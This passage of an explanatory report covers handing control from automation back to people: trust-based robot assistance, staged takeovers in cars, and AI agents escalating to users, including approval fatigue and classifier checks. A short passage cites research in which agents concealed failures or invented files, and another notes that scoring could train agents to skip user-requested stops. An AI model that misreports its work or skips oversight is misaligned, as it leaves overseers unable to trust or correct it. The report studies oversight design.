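This equals the 1 point for asking when b is 0.73. Mangalindan and colleagues calculated their rule to maximise the score over the long run, but this one-step calculation gives the same threshold, so the prospect of rebuilding trust by asking seems to have little effect on it. The evidence that asking rebuilds trust is also weak, because the 13% in the table has a standard error of 17 percentage points.

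The threshold also depends heavily on the penalty for failure. If a failure lost 5 points instead of 4, asking would give the better immediate score for every hard item, even if the supervisor's trust were certain to be high. Trust affects the decision only when the penalty is fairly small, which is a serious limitation for cars.

In a second experiment, 18 new participants worked with this robot and with one that didn't estimate trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-based rule and 69 without it. A robot that asked for help with every hard item, without estimating trust, would score about 76 based on the first experiment's figures. The team didn't test such a robot, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from estimating trust.

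### What the trust estimate misses

Neither experiment measured whether supervisors were ready when the robot asked for help, or recorded whether they were looking at the robot or knew where its arm was. The researchers also excluded the data of six people in the first experiment and two in the second, for reasons that included inattention and constantly checking a phone. That is reasonable when fitting a model of trust, but handbacks are most dangerous for inattentive supervisors.

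Inattention also distorts the estimate of trust. Software that counts only interruptions could easily mistake a busy supervisor for a trusting one, since neither is likely to interrupt. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, addressed part of this problem by giving 11 students a second task, keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. Their model estimates both trust and engagement in the ball task, each on a scale of about 0 to 10. For a hard item and a trust level of 7, it predicts that raising engagement from 7 to 9 raises the chance of letting the robot continue from 82% to 91%. With engagement at 8, raising trust from 5 to 7 raises that chance only from 82% to 87%.

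The robot in this experiment stopped and waited after asking for help, so supervisors could finish with the ball before helping it. Readiness was therefore much less urgent than it is in a moving car.

Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, tried a scheme for vehicles that keep moving. Every three seconds, the software updated its estimate of the person's trust from the robot's failures, the person's interventions, and button presses reporting that trust had risen or fallen. If trust dropped far enough below its peak in the previous 15 seconds, the robot slowed down and smoothed its steering to look hesitant and prompt the person to step in. The drop needed to trigger this differed for each person.

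Forty-six people supervised a simulated drone with this system. A version that slowed to 80% of normal speed ranked best for perceived collaboration and trust (p = 0.003), but its lead in ground covered and interventions needed was less certain (p = 0.061). When 12 of the participants used the system in a real car, neither ranking showed a significant difference. Unlike in ordinary driving, a sound prompted them every five seconds to report changes in trust. One participant was so busy pressing the buttons that they took a while to realise the car was in control.

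### Whether excessive trust means low readiness

Both schemes respond to low or falling trust, so the person who gets control has probably just seen the machine do something worrying. A car that handed back control because its driver trusted it too much would probably be handing it to someone who was not watching.

Several studies support this concern. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Hergeth and co-workers in which drivers who trusted the automation more checked it less often while doing another task. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, also found that drivers with higher trust paid less attention to monitoring, and that trust affected how quickly drivers responded when control passed between driver and automation.

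Other findings suggest that trust and attention are only loosely linked. In the experiment with the moving ball, the fitted model shows that people paid less attention to the ball after the robot failed, as expected, in three of four comparisons. The differences are small, however, and the fourth goes slightly the other way. Xu found that trust ratings depended more on the supervisor's personality and general attitude to automation than on what the robot had done. A high rating may therefore come from a trusting person who is still paying attention.

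Trust can also make people less ready to take over without changing where they look, as it did for the drivers in Victor's experiment who hit an object in plain view. So the concern is justified, but estimating trust is a poor substitute for checking readiness, whether trust is high or low.

A handback may not correct excessive trust. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's model, trust after each item is 0.92 times its previous value plus an amount that depends on what happened. A request for help with a hard item adds 0.52, so repeated requests pull trust towards 0.52/0.08 = 6.5 out of 10. A supervisor's trust would fall only from 9 to 8.8 after one request, and it would take 11 requests in a row to bring it down to 7.5. These figures come from only 11 people, but other evidence also suggests that handbacks are a weak way to reduce trust. Ayoub and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers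 trusted a car more after a drive with three takeover requests, and another in which people whose first drive had no requests did not lose trust when requests came later.

Their own study suggests that behaviour changes more slowly than stated trust. Forty-two students first watched ten videos in which an automated car always succeeded or always failed. They then watched 20 more in which it handled 95%, 80% or 70% of situations. Their trust ratings soon matched the car's performance, but their choices about whether to take over still reflected the first ten videos. Because the students only answered questions about videos, the study can't show how long this effect would last on the road.

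A machine can respond to an estimate of trust without handing over control. If drivers trust it too much, it could show them simple cues about its reliability, which helped over-trusting participants in another experiment that Ayoub and colleagues cite. If they trust it too little, it could slow down, as Xu's vehicles did, or choose a route with fewer situations that worry them. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, tested this kind of route planning with 22 people in a simulator. The 11 who took a route chosen with trust in mind generally gave more positive answers about the drive than the other 11 did. The result is encouraging, though the sample was small. Even so, a poor estimate of trust does much less harm when it leads to a longer route than when it leads to a badly timed handback.

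### A staged handback at the roadworks

A staged handback tries to make the driver ready before control passes, instead of inferring readiness from trust. The table shows how one might work at the roadworks if map data gave the car 30 seconds' notice at 100 km/h.

| Seconds to the cones | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Early alert | The car asks the driver to watch the road and keeps driving |
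| 15 | Takeover request | The car asks the driver to take the wheel and keeps driving |
| 12 | Check of readiness | The car confirms that the driver is looking ahead and holding the wheel |
| 12 to 9 | Shared control | The driver's share of the steering rises from nothing to all of it |
| 9 | Release | The automation switches off, and the driver changes lanes |
| 5 | Safe stop, if the driver hasn't passed the check | The car brakes at 4 m/s² and stops about 40 metres before the cones |

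The stages take time. Three seconds of shared control and four seconds for the lane change take seven seconds in total, so a driver who passes the check six seconds before the cones is too late. The car should then keep control and stop, even though the driver is now ready.

### Early alerts

Of these stages, the early alert has the best evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' study of monitoring requests, people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove them through town. Twelve seconds before each of five pedestrian crossings, the car asked them to monitor the road. A parked lorry or a bus stop hid the pavement. At two of the crossings, pedestrians stepped out seven seconds after the alert, and the car issued a takeover request and switched its automation off. At the other three, nothing happened.

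Drivers looked up after 0.7 seconds on average. Those who readied their hands began moving them after 2.1 seconds, and those who readied their feet began after 3.2 seconds. The seven seconds before the takeover request were therefore enough for most of this preparation. Zhang and colleagues also summarise an earlier analysis of the same experiment, which compared the two-step system with takeover requests alone. With the early alert, drivers responded faster, kept a longer minimum time to collision, and rated workload, trust and acceptance more favourably.

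Whether people prepared to take over depended on what had happened at earlier crossings. By the third crossing, all three people who had already taken over twice got their hands ready, compared with three of the six who had not taken over at all. All four who had taken over twice prepared their feet, compared with none of the four who had not taken over. (The group sizes differ because the cameras did not always capture both hands and feet.) The groups are tiny, but the pattern fits earlier research on false alarms. Some people also looked up only briefly and went back to the game before the alert ended.

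This matters because people who prepared braked faster. At the second takeover, people with a foot over the brake pedal responded in 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.0 seconds for those whose feet were well away from it. Foot position may not explain the whole gap, since people who prepare may also be more careful or quicker. Nobody in this part of the experiment had more than three alerts in a row without a takeover, and everyone probably expected one eventually, so preparation could fall further in everyday use.

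### Checking readiness

Some drivers will ignore the early alert or only glance up, so the car needs a separate check before it releases control. A gaze-tracking camera is not enough, because the driver also has to understand the situation.

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tested whether sensors on the body can do better. Thirty-one people spent 24 minutes in a simplified aircraft simulator, where they monitored dials, steered when an autopilot failed, answered radio calls and balanced fuel tanks. The sensors recorded their eye movements, heartbeat, breathing, sweating and two measures of brain activity. About every two minutes, the simulator paused and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness.

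Models built from the sensor data explained 36% of the variation in total scores on new observations. They explained 14% for perception, 26% for projecting what would happen next, and none for comprehension. Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals carry useful information about all three levels, because models trained on shuffled scores did worse. That conclusion is too strong for comprehension, where the model predicted no better than guessing the average score every time. The poor result may be partly due to the test, because six yes-or-no questions are a noisy measure of understanding.

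Explaining 36% of the variation reduces the typical error by only about 20%, because the square root of the unexplained share, 0.64, is 0.8. If actual and predicted awareness follow bell curves, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. A system that used such a model to flag the tenth of people with the lowest predicted awareness would find only about four in ten of those who really were in the lowest tenth, and about six in ten of its flags would be wrong. That might be accurate enough to prompt an extra warning, but not to decide who gets control of a car.

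The sensors are also impractical. Eye-tracking and brain activity were the most useful signals, but few drivers will wear the electrodes needed to measure brain activity. For now, a better check is probably to have the driver show some understanding, such as by confirming which lane is closed. This would take time and need testing.

### Blending the controls

Once the driver has passed the check, the car can pass control gradually. The simplest method is a weighted average,

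u = λ·u_human + (1 − λ)·u_machine,

where u is the steering angle the car carries out and λ is the driver's share of control. When λ is 0 the machine has full control, and when it is 1 the driver does. Suppose the machine is steering at 12° and the driver's control is at 0°. An instant switch would move the steering by 12° at once. If λ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over three seconds, then after t seconds

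u = (t/3) × 0° + (1 − t/3) × 12° = 12° − 4t°.

The steering angle falls steadily from 12° to 0° over three seconds. This prevents a jolt, but if the road bends and the car still needs 12°, blending only makes it leave the lane more gradually. That gives the driver a few seconds to notice and correct the steering.

Blending also weakens a driver's emergency correction. If the driver steers 30° to avoid something one second into the blend while the machine holds 0°, the car steers only 10°. If the driver turns the control further to compensate, the same movement will have three times the effect two seconds later. Averaging the two inputs can even be worse than following either one. If the driver steers 10° left around an obstacle and the machine steers 10° right, equal shares take the car straight into it. A blending system therefore needs a way to detect conflict and give one side full control.

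The formula suits joysticks and cars without a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. In an ordinary car, the driver and motor turn the same steering wheel, so their steering angles can't differ. Designers can instead use haptic shared control, in which both apply force to the wheel. The driver feels which way the motor is pulling and can push against it. During a handback, the motor's force fades as the driver takes over. Shared steering kept drivers more involved in the research mentioned earlier, but that research covered continuous assistance, not the few seconds of a handback.

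Control rooms have an older solution called bumpless transfer. Suppose an automatic controller is holding a valve 65% open while the manual dial still reads 40%. Switching to manual would suddenly close the valve by 25 percentage points. With bumpless transfer, the manual setting follows the controller's output, so the operator starts at 65% and the valve stays still until the operator moves it. When control returns to automatic, the controller adjusts its internal calculation to start from the operator's setting. Control passes all at once in both directions, so the operator and the controller don't have to share it.

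A smooth transfer can hide a problem, though. The valve may be at 65% because the controller has been compensating for a leak, the kind of hidden fault Bainbridge worried about. The operator takes over with the correct setting and no sign that anything is wrong, so the display should show how far the setting is from normal and which way it has been moving.

### Who is in charge

Gradual transfers also make it harder to know who is in control. Partway through one, a driver who feels the car respond to the wheel may assume that the automation has switched off, or that it will still prevent a mistake. The pilots of Flight 447 faced a related problem when the rules governing their sticks changed. A clear display of who is steering and a distinct signal when the automation releases control would help.

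*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) compared instantly switching a mobile robot's autonomy with gradually adjusting it according to estimates of the operator's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in the operator. The gradual method reduced operators' workload by 14.3% and raised usability by 9.9%. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) let either the operator or the software change the robot's level of autonomy. In simulation, this improved navigation and reduced workload compared with letting only the operator change it. With a real robot, however, the operator and the software conflicted over control.

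Letting the software switch control may also affect trust. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), operators' average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 over five trials when both sides could switch, and did not change significantly when only the operator could. Participants in the grocery experiment also trusted the robot more after working with the trust-based rule (50.7 against 44.9 on a questionnaire), although the robot's success rate with hard items was still 75%. If higher trust leads people to monitor less, these schemes may leave them less ready for the next handback.

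### Combinations still to test

None of these experiments combined the stages. The monitoring-request study had no readiness check and no shared control, because the automation switched off as soon as it issued the takeover request. Smith and colleagues predicted awareness but did not use the predictions to decide when people got control. The trust-based schemes did not check readiness before a handback. For steering, *Mutual trust based human-machine shared steering control of intelligent vehicles* (2025) notes that designers rarely consider trust when dividing authority between driver and machine.

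The stages could interfere with one another. An early alert might make drivers look ready without helping them understand the scene, so more of them would pass the readiness check and then steer badly. Drivers who know that control will pass to them gradually might prepare less carefully. A test would need to compare an early alert, a readiness check and blending, separately and together, with the same total warning time, and measure how people drive after the automation releases control.

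It would also have to count the ready drivers whom the check rejects. In the illustrative population used earlier, 2,700 drivers in a million take longer than ten seconds to respond. If a readiness check wrongly and persistently rejected 1% of drivers, it would cause about 10,000 needless stops per million requests, nearly four times as many stops as the slow drivers would cause.

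## AI agents and chatbots that pass work to a person

An AI agent that gets stuck partway through a task can usually save its work and wait until someone has time to look at it, whereas a car that hands back control in stages has only seconds to get its driver ready. The table shows the four main forms of escalation.

| Form | Example | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | A coding agent wants to run a command that deletes files | One action to allow or refuse |
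| Clarifying question | An agent writing a quarterly report doesn't know whether the user means calendar or fiscal quarters | A question, while the agent keeps the task |
| Return of the workspace | A browser agent stops at a payment page, or a coding agent leaves a half-finished change | The rest of the task, in whatever state the agent left it |
| Transfer to staff | A chatbot can't settle a dispute over a refund | A conversation with a customer who is already waiting |

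When an agent can wait for an answer, the person is not under time pressure but still has to catch up. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database. After 40 minutes it stops because two entries for the same customer give different addresses. To answer well, the person needs to know which records the agent has already moved, how it settled earlier conflicts and whether the old database is intact. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but for this person a choice the agent made half an hour ago may matter more than anything on the screen. That choice may be recorded only deep in a long log.

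### How often people step in

The AI company Anthropic has published the most detailed usage figures, mainly for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the agent about ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

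Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions per turn are a poor measure of attention. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Turns are probably also longer when people let the agent run, which leaves more time to interrupt. If those turns lasted twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than the beginners made. People also interrupt for different reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

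The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to seek approval. Claude itself sorted the sessions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate, and they don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

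The agent's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a later change to the approval system made the agent work nine times longer between interruptions. People therefore get fewer handbacks, but have to reconstruct more of the agent's work at each one.

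Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent wears users down. Users have to approve actions, judge results and keep track of the agent's plan while trying to get their own work done. As in Bainbridge's control rooms, the more the machine does, the less practice the person gets. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that Bainbridge's operators did not face. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever comes with a fluent, confident summary, training could produce more such summaries and even less scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

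One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper's reply is that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. Experienced Claude Code users have clearly adapted, though it remains unclear whether their new habits let them catch the actions that matter.

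### Approving by habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because base rates affect approvals just as they affect takeover requests. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them.

The same article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

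The decline within sessions fits the idea that people stop reading prompts after approving many of them, although people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so habit formed during the session can't be the main explanation. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. An engineer looking after a live database would probably do better, though the experiment can't show by how much.

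The article also reports that, among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds it easy to believe that automated checks work better than constant approval by people. But he also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

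Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's plans in August 2026. The agent still goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Someone who has seen no prompts for an hour then has to judge the agent's actions just after it has attempted several that the classifier considered dangerous. Unlike the autopilot of Flight 447, the agent can wait for an answer.

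Reading approval prompts more carefully would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user approval played a part in 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give users enough information to judge the action. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

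People also learn to dismiss permission prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people, of whom only three said they read the prompts carefully and 13 said they chose "always allow" just to dismiss them. The study also tested a design that offered narrower permissions, such as access to one folder. Participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often with this design, but each one was limited, whereas the ordinary "always allow" covered everything a tool could do. The size of the effect is uncertain with only 16 people, but the approach is sensible because it makes the easy choice less dangerous.

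Restricting what an agent can access also reduces how often it asks for permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, cut permission prompts by 84%. However, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying inside their permitted workspace. The same study warns against systems that learn what to allow from past approvals, because those approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than consent.

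Habit may also affect slower, more deliberate reviews. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects during 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

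Yu and colleagues think habit best explains this pattern, but they had no measure of code quality. All four main agents received updates that year, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. Even in the later period, reviewers approved little more than a third of what they saw, so approval was far from automatic. People also look more closely at some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Users have evidently read the plans they reject, though those plans may be inconvenient rather than dangerous.

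### Taking over work that someone else did

A person who approved every step may still not understand the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research by Dhanorkar and co-workers in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes treated passing tests as proof that it was correct. Passing tests are particularly weak evidence if the agent also wrote them, because the same misunderstanding of the task can then appear in both the code and the tests.

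Users make few of the choices they would need to understand to take over from an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each message from the user set off about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. People remember what they produce themselves better than what they read (the generation effect), so users will probably remember little of the agent's work.

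The same data are also the best evidence that this matters less than it seems. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a verified success, such as passing tests or saved work, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than a coding background. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, and everyone else 5% to 7%. An accountant who knows exactly what a reconciliation script must do can apparently direct an AI to fix it without reading every line.

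That conclusion holds only while the agent is available to make the repair. The sessions don't show whether the accountant could fix the script alone, or whether anyone could maintain it a year later. The link between expertise and success is also partly circular, because Claude rated both from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent, rather than the agent correcting the user.

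### Whether agents ask when instructions are incomplete

An agent that never asks questions avoids interrupting its user but may complete the wrong task. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. They left three to five essential details missing or unclear in each task and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 86% to 5%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to decide what to ask.

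The agents' judgement was better than the collapse suggests. Missing one detail was enough to fail a task, so an agent could ask most of the right questions and still usually fail. Claude obtained 61% of the missing details in the database tasks. If its chances of getting each detail were independent, then on a task with four missing details it would get all of them in about 14% of attempts. It would succeed at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the actual result.

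Newer models do better, at least when they are told to ask. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs. Agents questioned a simulated client, then had to build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after questioning the client. Models still misstated 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

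Without such an instruction, agents working in a browser rarely ask useful questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds restated 74 tasks in their own words. Average task completion across nine models fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the restated ones. The agents asked 609 questions, but only 24% concerned something the user had left out. On tasks that involved finding information, only two models asked anything in more than 5% of runs. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the loss.

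The benchmark also shows how scoring can discourage a correct handback. One user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent prepared the offer and stopped. The user gave it top marks, but the automatic check failed the task because the agent had not sent the offer. Stops that users had requested made up 11% of the cases that lost points. Training agents to maximise such scores would teach them to skip these stops.

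Phone agents have a similar problem. In *iPrefBench* (2026), the best agent obtained just 44% of the information that only the user could provide, and between 60% and 77% of agents' questions were necessary. Training can help. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time, so it had not just learned to ask about everything.

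The timing of clarification also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of an agent's instructions and supplied it at a set point in the work. The table shows how often agents on one benchmark succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing source of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
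| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that has misunderstood the goal builds everything on that mistake, so a correction loses most of its benefit early in the task. An agent that lacks a data source, however, can do other work first and may find the source itself. Telling the agent about data very late even seemed to do harm, perhaps because it disrupted nearly finished work to use the information, but the groups were small. When three models could ask questions freely in similar office tasks, one asked in 52% of sessions, another in 23% and the third in none. The two that asked did so, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, which is much too late for a question about the goal. These were older models, and newer ones may time their questions better.

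### A rule for when to ask

An agent should ask if the expected loss that the person prevents is greater than the cost of interrupting:

(risk without the person − risk with the person) × cost of the error > cost of the interruption.

In an illustrative case, an action has a 5% chance of causing a $1,000 error, and interrupting someone to approve it costs $10 of their time. An attentive person who cuts the risk to 1% saves an average of 0.04 × $1,000 = $40, more than the interruption costs, but someone who approves by habit and cuts it only to 4.5% saves $5. The expected loss without review is $50, so the person must catch at least a fifth of the errors to justify the interruption. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, which would be too few.

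If an automated check first removes 89% of the risk, only $5.50 of expected loss remains, so even a perfect reviewer isn't worth $10. If the error would cost $100,000, however, the check leaves an expected loss of $550, and an attentive reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining errors saves $440. This supports Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

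The risk when a person reviews an agent's actions also depends on how often the agent asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that beyond a certain point, sending more actions for review makes the system less safe. To extend the illustrative figures, suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, of which ten carry the 5% risk and 90 carry a risk of 0.1%. If it asks only about the ten, an attentive reviewer saves $400 and the interruptions cost $100. If it asks about all 100 and the reviewer starts approving by habit, catching one error in ten, the saving falls to $59 and the interruptions cost $1,000. Even at $1 per habitual click, the reviews would cost more than they saved. The paper's results come from a model rather than a study of real reviewers, so they don't establish where that point lies for a particular company.

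Agents also have to estimate the risk, and they may do it badly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it would require from the user. In four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this matched or beat the best hand-set confidence thresholds. But *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adapted a similar rule and found that, among the questions the rule approved, the agent's estimate of a question's value did not correlate with a judge's rating. Agents with a fixed limit on interruptions did better with the same burden on the user. Agents are right to weigh benefit against effort, but a limit on the number of questions may work better until they can estimate both.

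The calculation becomes harder when several agents share one person, since every question delays the others, much as in Waymo's request queue. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search existing records for missing information before they ask. If there is a probability p that the records contain the answer, and each search finds an answer that is there with probability a, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

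p·a·(1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p·(1 − a)^k).

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is somewhere the agent can search (p = 0.6), and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there (a = 0.5). The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. Each failure makes it more likely that only the person knows the answer, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

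In this model, an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, whereas a car approaching a hazard can do neither. In 864 simulated cases, Wang and colleagues' proposed policy had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the agents know the odds, so the reduction in a real office could be much smaller.

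### Chatbots that transfer customers to staff

Customer service chatbots commonly transfer a customer to an employee when the customer asks for a person, when the chatbot repeatedly fails to understand the customer, or when a rule reserves a decision, such as a large refund, for staff. The employee usually knows nothing about the case, so the customer has to start again unless the employee receives the customer's identity and request, the steps the chatbot has tried, and anything it has promised.

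The trigger can also depend on how many staff are free. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. That shortens the queue, but some customers who would have reached a person on a quiet day stay with the chatbot. A company that measured only the wait after a transfer would see an improvement, even if those customers never got their problems solved.

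The usual measure of a chatbot's success is the share of conversations it handles without staff, which includes customers who give up. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot, which solves 600 problems and transfers 250 people, while 150 give up. The company can report that the chatbot handled 75% of conversations without staff, although it solved only 60% of the problems. To judge a transfer fairly, a company would need to start timing at the customer's first message, and check whether the problem was solved and whether the customer had to explain it twice.

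Good average results can coexist with lower quality, as they did at the payments company Klarna. In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. It reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that solving a problem took under 2 minutes instead of 11. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

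Both accounts could be true. A chatbot that answers the easy questions quickly brings down the average time and leaves staff with harder cases that take longer. Klarna's averages give little information about the customers the assistant couldn't help, for whom the transfer matters. Siemiatkowski's remark isn't a measurement, so it can't show whether the problem was the chatbot's answers, the transfers or the shortage of staff.

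### Rights to reach a person

Some laws give customers the right to be transferred to a person, rather than leaving that decision to the company. Since 19 June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers ask for a person when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the customer signs a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. In December 2025, Spain adopted a broader customer service law that covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy. After a year to adapt, they must let customers speak to a person on request and answer 95% of calls within about three minutes.

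The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an older right to human intervention, which covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit, but only if they are based solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues point out that most AI systems probably do not meet this condition because a person plays some part, and that customers may learn very little about what the person does. Customers could therefore lose this right because an employee approves the software's decisions by habit, even though that approval gives them no real protection. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

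A right to reach a person is worth having, but it doesn't ensure that the person is ready. Spain's three-minute limit prevents the kind of long wait that Waymo's cars had in San Francisco, but an employee who answers in time may still have no record of the chat and no authority to change the outcome.

### What the agent should hand over

Agents can prepare a person to take over in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

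| What the agent provides | Advantage | Weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Quick to read | May leave out a mistake | Mitchell and colleagues propose checking summaries against the raw log, but do not test this |
| List of actions taken | Shows the steps, not just the agent's account of them | Long, and commands can hide their effects | Incident reports show that commands alone often leave users unable to judge |
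| Open decision, such as a plan or a choice | Directs attention to what the person must settle | The agent may frame the choice badly | Users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but this is usage data and not an experiment |
| Reversible state | Limits the harm from a wrong decision | Impossible for some actions, such as a sent email | *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable, but does not test it |

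A summary alone is the riskiest of these. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or invented files, and a person who reads only the agent's account has no way to notice. A reversible state is the most useful when it is available, because it protects even people who approve by habit. It should be available fairly often, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. However, Claude made that judgement too, and a small share of a very large number of actions can still include some disasters.

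The designs work better together. For the database task, the agent could report that it has moved 4,200 of 10,000 records, that it settled three earlier conflicts by keeping the newer address, and that the old database is unchanged. It could then ask which address to keep for this customer and link to both entries and the three earlier decisions. The person can answer in a few seconds, or notice that the newer address isn't always the right one and reverse the earlier choices.

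Some people who get a handback don't want the whole task. Blind people interviewed for *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs, sometimes wanted an agent only to tell them where they were, what options they had and what to do next. The same information would suit most people who return to a half-finished task. The interviewees also wanted the agent to check with them before steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files.

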